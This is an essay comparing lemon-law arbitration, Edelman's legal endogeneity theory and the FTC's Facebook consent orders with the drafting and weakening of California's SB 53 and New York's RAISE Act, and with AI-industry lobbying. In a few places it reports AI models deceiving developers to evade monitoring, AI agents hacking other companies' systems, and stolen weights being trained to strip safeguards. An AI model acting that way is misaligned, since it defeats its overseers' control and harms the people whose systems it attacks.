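Most of the differences look neutral. Trainers in California taught arbitrators that asking a buyer how a defect affected the use of the car helped one side prove its case. But the buyer had usually never been to a hearing before, unlike the manufacturer's representative. Vermont's board members thought it their duty to ask, because many buyers did not know they had to show a "substantial impairment" of the car's use, value or safety.

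California's trainers also discouraged arbitrators from appointing independent technical experts, saying this took time. Manufacturers often brought their own experts and buyers rarely did, so the arbitrator usually heard only the company's account of the fault. Vermont's board included an expert who could contradict the company's account.

Informal procedures also favoured the better-prepared side. One California programme gave each party 20 minutes to present its case, a limit adopted after a few manufacturers complained that buyers took too long. It also accepted hearsay (second-hand evidence), which in practice helps whoever has more documents, though in theory it helps buyers without lawyers. Vermont set no time limit, excluded hearsay and required both sides to file documents at least five days before the hearing.

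The training also changed what the buyer could win. The manual contained selected statutes and cases with the organisation's interpretation of them, and trainers forbade arbitrators to do further legal research. The trainers taught that a buyer who had met the legal presumption might still get only another repair. Buyers, manufacturers and state regulators told researchers that they did not consider an award of another repair a win for the buyer.

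Talesh did not claim that the design caused the gap between 30% and 59%. Two states are too few to show that, and neither state would let him see buyers' complaints, so he could not check whether claims were equally strong in both. Settlements do not explain the gap, since 28% of Vermont cases and 30% of California cases settled before a hearing. California's figure leaves out any buyer who rejected a decision and later won in court. But Talesh reported that buyers across all 50 states fared about as badly in private programmes as in California's, and better in the 13 states that ran their own. Something peculiar to California or Vermont is therefore less likely to explain the gap.

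### Legal endogeneity in employment law

In California, the manufacturers' idea of a proper remedy entered statutes and then court decisions. Sociologists who follow Lauren Edelman's work call this legal endogeneity, in which courts and agencies come to accept regulated organisations' own idea of compliance as the law. Edelman developed the theory from US employment discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in general terms without specifying how employers should comply, and employers responded by creating anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. Some of this was symbolic compliance, which looks like obedience to a law but may change little in practice. Lawyers then presented these structures to judges as evidence that an employer had not discriminated.

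Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. According to Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, the researchers listed federal trial and appeal court opinions in date order and took every fiftieth. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then coded whether the judge in each opinion mentioned each of 45 kinds of employer structure, treated it as relevant, and deferred to it.

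Deference meant that a court inferred from the existence of a structure that an employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether the structure worked. In one case from 2000, the employer's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in the plaintiff's case was the man she accused. The court still counted the policy in the employer's favour and wrote that "any reasonable policy will do".

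The 2011 study found that deference increased over the period. Judges deferred most often when the plaintiff had little power and when the legal theory depended on something that could not be observed directly, such as an employer's intention. Using the same sample, Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred, even after controlling for the judge's politics, the type of claim and the plaintiff's organisational backing. The effect was larger for liberal judges, so a general sympathy for business does not explain it. They found that judges deferred to 0.40 structures per opinion and scrutinised 0.42, so roughly half of the structures that judges weighed passed without a real check.

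The link between deference and employers' victories can be read another way. A judge who has already decided for the employer on other grounds may cite its policies in passing, in which case the deference is partly a result of the decision. This objection applies less to the rise in deference over time. Some structures also work. Krieger and colleagues cited research in which goals that employers were accountable for raised the numbers of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a review essay on Edelman's later book, similarly argues that compliance shaped by business is not always harmful.

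### Frontier AI frameworks as self-written rules

The frontier AI laws give companies more control over the content of the rules than the lemon laws do, but less control over who applies them. The lemon laws set the remedy and the number of repairs, and the manufacturers' programmes decided which buyers received the remedy. California's SB 53 requires a frontier AI framework to cover topics such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights, but the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards. If the company is accused of breaking its framework, a judge will decide the case rather than a company programme.

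Car manufacturers had their panels before legislators wrote them into law. Similarly, several AI developers had published safety frameworks before any state required one, and they then lobbied over the laws that required them.

*Working Law* (Edelman 2016) identifies three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. All three apply to SB 53. The law requires companies to describe their approach to each topic but sets no minimum quality for the approach. Law firms already publish guidance on the new duties, and in-house compliance staff will turn it into procedures.

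The lack of outcome measures is a greater problem for frontier AI than it was for cars. Talesh could count refunds, and an employer's critics can count how many women it promotes. No one can count the catastrophes that a good framework prevented, so a careful company and a careless one may have the same record for years.

New York and Illinois allow a good-faith defence for false statements about risk, which could lead judges to the kind of deference that Edelman studied. A developer might point to its safety committee and written review process, much as manufacturers pointed to their dispute programmes. Whether this evidence should help the developer depends on facts such as whether the committee ever delayed a release, and a judge would have to ask for them.

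The parallel is weakest where a framework makes a definite promise. If a company promises outside testers at least 14 days with every new model before release, then releases one after five, the Attorney General could prove the violation with little more than the dates when testers got the model and when it was released. If the framework promised only "appropriate" outside testing, the state would have to prove that five days was too few, which is close to the kind of question on which judges in the employment cases deferred most.

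Publication also helps, because anyone can compare a published framework with what the company does, except for the parts it redacts, whereas the lemon-law programmes kept their complaint files closed. Employees can make this comparison with inside knowledge. OpenAI already faces an allegation that it broke its own framework. A legislature would also have struggled to write rules this specific for a technology that changes every few months, and a company can update its own document faster than a state can amend a statute.

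The same freedom lets a company remove a promise that has become inconvenient. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Critics can then see that the promise is gone, but the Attorney General cannot enforce it against later conduct. For example, a company that promised 14 days of testing can change this to "appropriate" testing before its next release without violating any rule. Embarrassment or pressure from customers and staff may restrain it, probably most strongly if it has advertised its caution.

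The state may still be able to enforce vague promises if someone independent examines the facts behind them. Vermont's board had its own technical expert, but a court hearing a suit under SB 53 will usually depend on each side's experts. The state would have to find an expert who understands frontier models, does not work for the industry, and is willing to testify against it.

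## How the US rules on frontier AI were written

Car manufacturers won much of what they wanted in California by changing the lemon law before it passed. AI companies had a similar opportunity in 2025, when California and New York both began with stricter frontier AI bills than they ended with. The late changes cut what companies must report, limited who can check on them and lowered the maximum penalties for violations. Companies had asked for many of these changes, but California has never disclosed who wrote its edits.

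### The veto of SB 1047

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down and submit their safeguards to outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and it would have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models. Winshell counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition. Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version.

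Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of by the risk they posed. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

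Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended outside assessments, incident reporting and protection for contractors as well as employees who report safety problems. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out these recommendations. The bill dropped the release ban and the new agency, and mainly required companies to disclose their own safety practices.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 even though it did not meet his main objection to SB 1047. Like the earlier bill, it selected developers by computing power, and its final text reserved the heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue. His experts had warned against thresholds based on a company's characteristics, because small companies can also build risky models. SB 53 fits better with his other argument, that rules should rest on evidence, because its frameworks and incident reports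 give the state evidence it did not have before.

### SB 53's last weeks

The bill was at its strongest in July 2025. On 29 August the Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides in private which bills go forward, advanced it with weaker terms. More edits followed in early September. The Assembly passed it 57–7 on 12 September, the Senate passed it 29–8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

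The 5 September edition of *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) lists thirteen late changes. They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and gave companies a defence for false statements made reasonably and in good faith. An earlier draft had required companies to publish their assessments of risks from models they use internally. The changes instead required them to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

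The July draft required companies to report the theft of model weights when it could lead to safety risks, but the final text requires a report only if someone dies or is injured. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, told Winshell that someone with full control of stolen weights could train away a model's safeguards. The state may therefore learn of a theft only after the thief has used the model to hurt people.

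The whistleblower clause also narrowed. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, officer or board member, but the final clause covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, another co-sponsor, said in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity.

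The same article went too far in arguing that the clause mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. According to the California Legislature's digest of the enacted law, the clause also covers a good-faith report of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or of a breach of the act. But an employee who reports a danger too small to count as catastrophic has no protection under this clause unless the company has also broken the act.

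A less noticed edit changed who receives the incident reports. Under the 2 September version, companies would have reported to the Attorney General, and the Department of Justice expected to need eight staff at about $2 million a year. Three days later, the bill was changed to send the reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead, and the department's expected costs then depended largely on whether the Attorney General sued. As a result, the only office that can seek penalties would not get the staff who would have read the reports. Cost may have been one reason for the change, since the department had told legislators that it could not absorb the expense.

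These edits reduced both the chance of a sanction and its size. The lower cap alone cut the maximum expected penalty by 90%. If the loss of audits and early reports also halved the chance of a sanction, that maximum would fall to a twentieth of the original.

Wiener's communications director said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. His staff would not say who had asked for particular edits. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to committees but no direct communication with Wiener's office, citing an exemption in the state's records law.

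The letters do show what some companies wanted and did not get. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, thanked Wiener for recent improvements but still opposed the bill. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and they objected to the revenue threshold and the quarterly reports on internal use. The bill passed with the threshold and the reports but without the grace period. OpenAI asked that companies following federal or international frameworks be treated as complying with state law. The final law allows something like this only for incident reporting, and only where the state has designated the federal standard as equivalent or stricter.

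### New York's rewrite

Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, set out the bill's four original aims in a memo: companies should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Amendments removed the audit and whistleblower clauses before the legislature voted, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores's office said that existing labour law already covered most of the whistleblower clause.

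Both houses passed the bill in June 2025. It still had penalties of $10 million and $30 million, and it banned developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to report safety incidents that had not yet hurt anyone but gave evidence of an increased risk. Of 79 letters to legislators, 73 supported the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026).

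Under New York's procedure, the industry then had six months to lobby a single official, the governor, who can wait until the end of the year to decide on a bill. She can also agree to sign it on condition that legislators pass a second bill, known as a chapter amendment, with the changes she wants. If the sponsors refuse, she may veto the bill.

In December, Governor Kathy Hochul sent legislators a draft that crossed out the whole act and replaced it with text almost identical to SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that companies had been urging her to bring the bill closer to California's law. According to MultiState, she had reportedly threatened a veto if the sponsors refused the changes.

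The sponsors won some concessions. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days, and Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe strong but unsuccessful efforts to extend it. The deal also created a developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) also reports two wording changes. Safety plans must explain how a company will "handle" risks, where Hochul's draft had said "approach", and must describe its measures in "detail". Such words can matter in court, because a company can more easily show that it has an approach to a risk than that it has handled it.

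Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025. She signed the amendment that replaced most of it on 27 March 2026.

The table compares the two laws before and after the late changes.

| | SB 53, summer 2025 drafts | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
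| Ban on releasing unsafe models | No | No | Yes | No |
| When must a company report stolen model weights? | When the theft could lead to safety risks | Only after death or injury | When the theft shows an increased risk of critical harm | Only after death or injury |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | From 2030 | None | None (dropped before the vote) | None |
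| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and board members | Employees in safety roles | None in the act (dropped before the vote) | None in the act |

The amended RAISE Act still requires some early warning. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, one of which requires no injury. A company must report a model that deceives it to evade its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This depends on the company noticing the deception and judging that the risk has risen. A company has to report loss of control only once someone has been hurt.

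One late change made the laws stricter. Earlier drafts in California and the June text in New York defined the worst harms as those involving 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final laws lowered the number to 50.

### Money and methods

Before 2025, technology companies mostly influenced AI bills by lobbying. They have since added election spending on a much larger scale, mainly through Leading the Future, a group of super PACs launched in August 2025. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but cannot coordinate with the candidates they support. Leading the Future wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules.

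Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker that draws on federal election filings, reports that the network has raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million across 50 races. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and its founders gave $50 million, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be pledges, or money held by an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors.

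Meta has concentrated on the states. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) names its two super PACs, the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. In Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*, a Meta spokesperson said that the regulatory environment in Sacramento "could stifle innovation" and endanger California's lead in technology.

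Ordinary lobbying costs far less. Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, according to California's records, while Meta's committees received 325 times as much. In New York, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) found that several large technology companies had increased their AI lobbying since 2023. Anthropic first registered to lobby in the state in July 2025, a month after the RAISE Act passed.

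The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also supports, spent more than $100,000 on online ads before Hochul's deadline and sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the act would destroy jobs. Hochul was raising money for her re-election at the time. Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, who leads the trade group Tech:NYC, helped her raise donations in San Francisco. Both groups had lobbied against the act. Bores, the act's sponsor, had also co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought Hochul nearly $250,000, with AI experts and software engineers among the guests.

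### The Bores primary

Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in a Manhattan district where the Democratic nominee was almost certain to win. Leading the Future made him its main target and spent $8.2 million against him, more than a fifth of all its election spending. The maximum penalties a New York court could impose on a developer for three violations would total $7 million, less than Leading the Future spent against Bores. The group was probably trying to influence future laws in other places too, since escaping penalties under the act could not repay the cost.

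Other groups, partly funded by Anthropic, then spent more than $10 million to support him by mid-June, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. City & State (2026) put the final total at $18 million, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put it at $19 million.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June. Lasher led by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and in his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them.

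The result is weak evidence of what the money achieved. Lasher was already the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave $10 million to support him. Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin supports AI regulation, so this is an ally's account.

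The spending may matter more as a warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who founded Chamber of Progress, a trade group that had opposed SB 53, told Rogelberg that these committees are partly signaling that legislators who regulate AI without the industry's input can expect attacks. Such a threat can work by keeping bills from being introduced, an effect that election results cannot measure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, is a counterexample. The White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, but he campaigned against AI money and won his race for the state Senate in June.

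### Competing explanations

There is good evidence that companies asked for weaker laws and largely got them. They wanted New York to follow California's SB 53, and Hochul proposed that. Andrew Gounardes, the act's Senate sponsor, said he "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and that Hochul's office would not move from California's approach. In California, a co-sponsor described the companies' requests on whistleblowers, and the bill's text moved toward those requests. But nobody has shown that donations or threats, rather than the companies' arguments, changed a decision.

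Election money from Leading the Future cannot explain the loss of New York's audit and whistleblower clauses, which were removed before the June vote, two months before the group existed. Its first large donations arrived on 22 August 2025, two weeks before California's last edits, so direct lobbying more likely weakened that bill.

Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memorandum, which said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The objection had some merit. The June text banned models that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and a developer could fairly ask how that would be judged. The amendment is more than twice as long as the act it replaced and specifies what a safety framework must cover. But vagueness does not explain the 90% cut in penalties or why a clear duty to report stolen weights became narrower.

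A wish for uniform rules explains more. On the day Hochul signed, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Companies save money when one set of documents satisfies two states. Shared definitions may also have helped New York defend its law against a White House that was attacking state rules as a patchwork. But higher fines in one state cost a company nothing extra if it obeys the law, so uniformity is a poor reason for cutting them. And New York kept a 72-hour deadline, which does require a separate procedure.

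Some developers supported the laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, telling legislators in a letter that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. It also argued that, without a law, competition could push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. This is a plausible reason to want regulation, since a law also binds a company's rivals. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an online encyclopedia article, records that both Anthropic and OpenAI supported New York's law after Hochul signed it. By then the companies knew that the governor and the sponsors had agreed to weaken it, so their support shows little about what they would have accepted in June.

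The companies also spent money against one another. By late June 2026, committees favouring stricter AI rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections, while those favouring lighter rules had spent $22 million. In his account of playing for rules, Galanter assumes that experienced parties on one side want roughly the same rules. Frontier AI companies do not, which gives legislators who want stronger laws a rich ally in Anthropic. But Anthropic's support has limits. It backed SB 53, which required companies to publish and follow their own safety plans, and its letter criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

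Legislators may also go easy on an industry without anyone asking them to. One estimate is that AI will add more than $400 billion to California's economy by 2030, and Wiener spent much of the September debate reassuring colleagues that his bill was "light touch". No lobbying record would show this kind of influence. It is not decisive everywhere, though, since in 2026 Illinois enacted the yearly outside audit requirement that both California and New York had dropped.

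### The federal order against state laws

Companies that prefer one national rule can also ask the federal government to remove state rules. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that did not comply and gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" state laws for the Justice Department's new AI Litigation Task Force.

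An executive order cannot repeal a state law. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state laws stay in force unless someone challenges them successfully. On 9 April 2026, xAI, which had already failed to get California's law on training data suspended, sued over Colorado's AI law, the only state AI law the order had named. The Justice Department joined the case later that month. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), this was apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

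The Colorado law imposes duties on employers, among others. The Justice Department's objections to it, reported in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), concerned diversity policy and the Constitution, and would not apply easily to a law about biological weapons and loss of control. Davis Wright Tremaine still considers SB 53 and the RAISE Act possible prime targets. A later White House policy framework also asked Congress to override state laws that regulate "AI development", which would directly affect both laws.

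Despite the order, New York completed its amendment in March 2026 and Illinois passed its law that summer. The threat of a federal suit may still weaken enforcement. An attorney general who sues a developer under SB 53 now has to consider that the Justice Department might intervene for the defendant, as it did for xAI. The company would then have a second experienced litigant on its side.

### The Joint Commitment

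In September 2026 the White House tried voluntary promises. After OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, Trump met technology executives on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

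The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether those models behave as intended. They also promised to work with independent auditors, to have an independent committee of the board review progress, and to prevent their systems from hacking others. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found no enforcement mechanism in the commitments. Trump called the document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who would sit on it (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

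The signatories disagreed about whether the text was only a first step. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called it a start. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu read as treating the matter as settled. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, and Congress had not agreed on any.

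The process resembles the making of the lemon laws, when manufacturers offered their own dispute programmes while legislators were considering stronger rules. The Brockmans had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president. No evidence connects that donation to the voluntary terms.

The commitment promises independent audits, which California and New York had dropped. A signatory can ignore that promise without breaking any law, unless it also writes the audits into the frontier AI framework that state law requires it to follow. The California Attorney General could then sue if the audits did not happen, which gives companies a reason to leave them out of the framework.

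## The Federal Trade Commission's orders against Facebook

A consent order is a settlement between an agency and a company that binds the company for years. A company that breaks one can face a large fine, whereas breaking a voluntary commitment carries no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has kept Facebook, now called Meta, under a consent order since 2012. The FTC has also opened an inquiry into AI developers, and a state attorney general could settle a first case under the frontier AI laws in a similar way.

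### The 2012 order

When it announced the settlement, the FTC (2012) said that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and had then repeatedly allowed others to see it. The agency's complaint had eight counts. It accused Facebook of, among other things, misleading users about its privacy settings and about how much of their information it shared with outside app developers, according to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020).

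To settle the case, Facebook agreed to get users' express consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed, and to run a "comprehensive privacy program". It also had to get an outside check of that programme within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years, as the privacy group EPIC explains in *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*.

Facebook paid no fine. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer who had worked at the FTC, wrote in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that companies almost never pay in a first privacy case unless consumers have directly lost money. Breaking the order, however, could cost Facebook up to $41,484 per violation, at the rate that applied when Gray wrote, and the government would not have to prove that anyone had been harmed. Under the frontier AI laws, a first breach already carries a penalty.

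Facebook's main duty under the order was to have a programme "reasonably designed" to "address" privacy risks. Gray pointed out that the order did not require reasonable privacy protection. In court, the government would have had to prove that the programme fell short of the order's standard. The FTC would also have had to hand the case to the Justice Department, which litigates the agency's claims for civil penalties. The outside checks therefore mattered more than they would have under a clearer rule.

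### How the assessments worked

FTC officials described these checks as audits, though the order used the vaguer word "assessment". David Vladeck, who then ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said that auditors would make sure the companies were keeping their promises. Another official expected each audit to take up to six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Facebook hired and paid the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and neither has published the terms. Facebook chose an "attestation" from the many kinds of audit available, as did Google, which was under a similar order. In an attestation, the company's managers make written claims, known as management assertions, about their own controls, and the accountant gives an opinion on those claims.

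Facebook's managers wrote the criteria that their programme had to meet. PwC checked for evidence that the controls existed and worked as the managers had described, and based its opinion on the managers' criteria. Both companies could have used the accounting profession's detailed privacy principles, but they wrote their own checklists instead.

Google's list had seven points, some of which any large company would meet, such as having a written privacy programme and employees working on it. The assessor confirmed, for example, that Google had a public privacy policy and trained some of its staff. "Testing" a control could mean no more than interviewing employees about it.

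Gray quoted a security specialist who compared the method to a high jump in which the company designs the bar and the assessor certifies that the company has cleared it. In another specialist's example, an assessor checks whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set up an account with a weak one. The privacy professionals' association IAPP drew the same distinction and noted that PwC appeared to concede it to the *New York Times*.

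Companies also write their own frontier AI frameworks, but they must publish them. The public saw Facebook's assessments only with large parts blacked out. Even the FTC automatically received only the first assessment and had to ask for later ones.

PwC's first assessment found that Facebook's programme met or exceeded the order's requirements, IAPP reported. Its 2017 assessment was also positive, and Courthouse News observed that it appeared to support Facebook's claim that it had strengthened its protections around outside apps. By the time of that assessment, Facebook knew that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had obtained data that an outside developer had collected from as many as 87 million profiles through a personality quiz.

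It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC about the misuse, according to Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook*. If Facebook did not, the assessment failed because it depended on managers to report their own problems. If Facebook did, PwC either judged one of the largest known misuses of Facebook data irrelevant to whether the programme worked, or left it out of the assessment.

Gray's analysis suggests that this was a general weakness. FTC privacy cases usually concern problems that a company overlooked or did not properly disclose, and managers are unlikely to list those among their assertions. Google's first assessment covered a period when the FTC was investigating it over the privacy of users of Apple's Safari browser, yet the public version does not mention the case. Gray saw only redacted copies, so the full assessments may cover more.

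The FTC could have looked further under the existing orders. Companies had to keep the materials behind each assessment and answer the agency's questions within ten days. In 2017 the government accused another company, Upromise, of breaking its order, partly by submitting assessments that were too narrow. But the FTC is small, and it had favored the assessments partly because it expected them to save its staff work.

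A company can also use a favourable assessment as a defence. In an earlier case against LifeLock, an identity-protection company, one FTC commissioner argued that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved. An agency that accepted this argument would defer to the company's paperwork, much as the judges did in Edelman's employment cases. Illinois, which will require yearly audits of frontier developers, could face the same argument in court.

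### The 2019 settlement

In 2019 the FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. It later listed three alleged breaches: misrepresenting how far users could control their data, misrepresenting what outside parties could see, and failing to run a privacy programme reasonably designed to address the risks. The government also accused Facebook of misleading users about phone numbers they had supplied for security.

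Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay a $5 billion penalty. This was more than 15 times the FTC's previous record for a privacy violation, according to *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky* (2019). The Benton Institute's *The FTC Fines Facebook* put the penalty at about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its 2018 profit, but less than 1% of its market value. As a share of revenue, the penalty was about three times the maximum fine that the EU AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose AI models.

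Spread over the seven years Facebook had been under the order, however, the penalty came to about $700 million a year, or 1.3% of its 2018 revenue. A company deciding in 2012 whether to comply would have had to reduce that figure further to account for the chance of not being caught.

The new order also changed how the FTC would supervise the company.

| | 2012 order | Order agreed in 2019, in force from 2020 |
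|---|---|---|
| What the assessor relies on | Mostly management's assertions, measured against management's own criteria | Facts that the assessor gathers; management's assertions cannot be the main basis |
| Who inside the company answers for compliance | Employees who run the privacy programme | Compliance officers, a board committee of directors who are not company officers, and Mark Zuckerberg personally |
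| Personal liability | None for false certifications | Civil and criminal penalties for Zuckerberg and the compliance officers if they certify falsely |
| Length | 20 years | 20 years from the new order |

Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the company is complying with its privacy programme, and every year that it is complying with the whole order (FTC, 2019). Facebook still selects the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, but the assessor meets the board committee without management present, according to JD Supra. Facebook may not mislead the assessor. The law firm Hunton noted that Facebook must also drop app developers who fail to justify their need for specific user data.

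In return, the FTC released Facebook and its officers and directors from all consumer protection claims under the agency's main statute that it had known of before 12 June 2019. Consumer Federation of America (2019) objected that there was "no reason for this", because the release would stop the FTC from acting on other problems it already knew about. Such a release also prevents outsiders from learning what those problems were, since no one will have to prove them.

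Two of the five commissioners dissented from the settlement. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) argued that the violations came directly from Facebook's business of tracking people to sell advertising, which the settlement did not change. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter thought the FTC should have taken the company to court. MIT Technology Review reported her dissent and noted that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked.

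The rise in Facebook's share price suggests that investors had feared something worse, such as limits on how the company used data. It doesn't prove that the penalty was too small to matter, because share prices respond to surprises and investors had long known that a penalty was possible.

District court judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement in April 2020, although outside groups had told him it was too lenient. He found that it went far enough, but warned that he would impose a harsher penalty if the company kept breaking the law or the order.

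### The attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC cited deficiencies in Meta's compliance that the new assessor had recently reported, and proposed to change the order without the company's agreement. The proposal would require Meta to pause new features and bar it from profiting from the data of users under 18. The FTC also wanted wider limits on facial recognition, according to Fortune (2024), and accused the company of misleading parents about its protections for children.

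An assessor who did not rely on management thus gave the agency information that PwC's reports had not. One example cannot prove that the new rules caused this, because a company that has just paid $5 billion will attract closer scrutiny anyway. Experiments on who chooses and pays auditors give better evidence. Better detection did not, however, quickly lead to stricter duties for Facebook.

Meta went to court over who had the power to change the order, rather than answer the FTC's allegations. The question arose from the unusual form of the 2019 settlement. The court's five-page order set the penalty and required Facebook to consent to a new FTC order, attached as "Attachment A", which contained nearly all the detailed duties. Meta could argue that only a judge could change those duties if they came from the court, but if they came from the FTC, the agency could rely on a statute that lets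 it modify its own orders.

Judge Kelly sided with the FTC in November 2023, ruling that the attachment was not part of his order and that he had no jurisdiction over the agency's proceeding. The appeals court reversed this in May 2025. Randolph (2025), in *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, wrote for the court that the two documents were unclear on whether the attachment was part of the order. He resolved this using Kelly's 2020 opinion, which had repeatedly treated the attached duties as part of it. The appeals court returned to Kelly the question of whether the FTC could make the changes.

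Meta also argued that it had never agreed to later changes. At a hearing (FTC, 2024), Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya asked why the company's earlier consent to modification did not still apply. Meta's lawyer replied that the 2012 order had contained a clear statement on the subject and that the 2020 order, which replaced it, did not. The dispute might have been much shorter if the FTC had kept that statement. Bedoya had expressed doubts in 2023 about the agency's authority to make the proposed changes, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With FTC In Fight With Meta Over Teens' Data*, but the FTC concluded in January 2025 that it had that authority.

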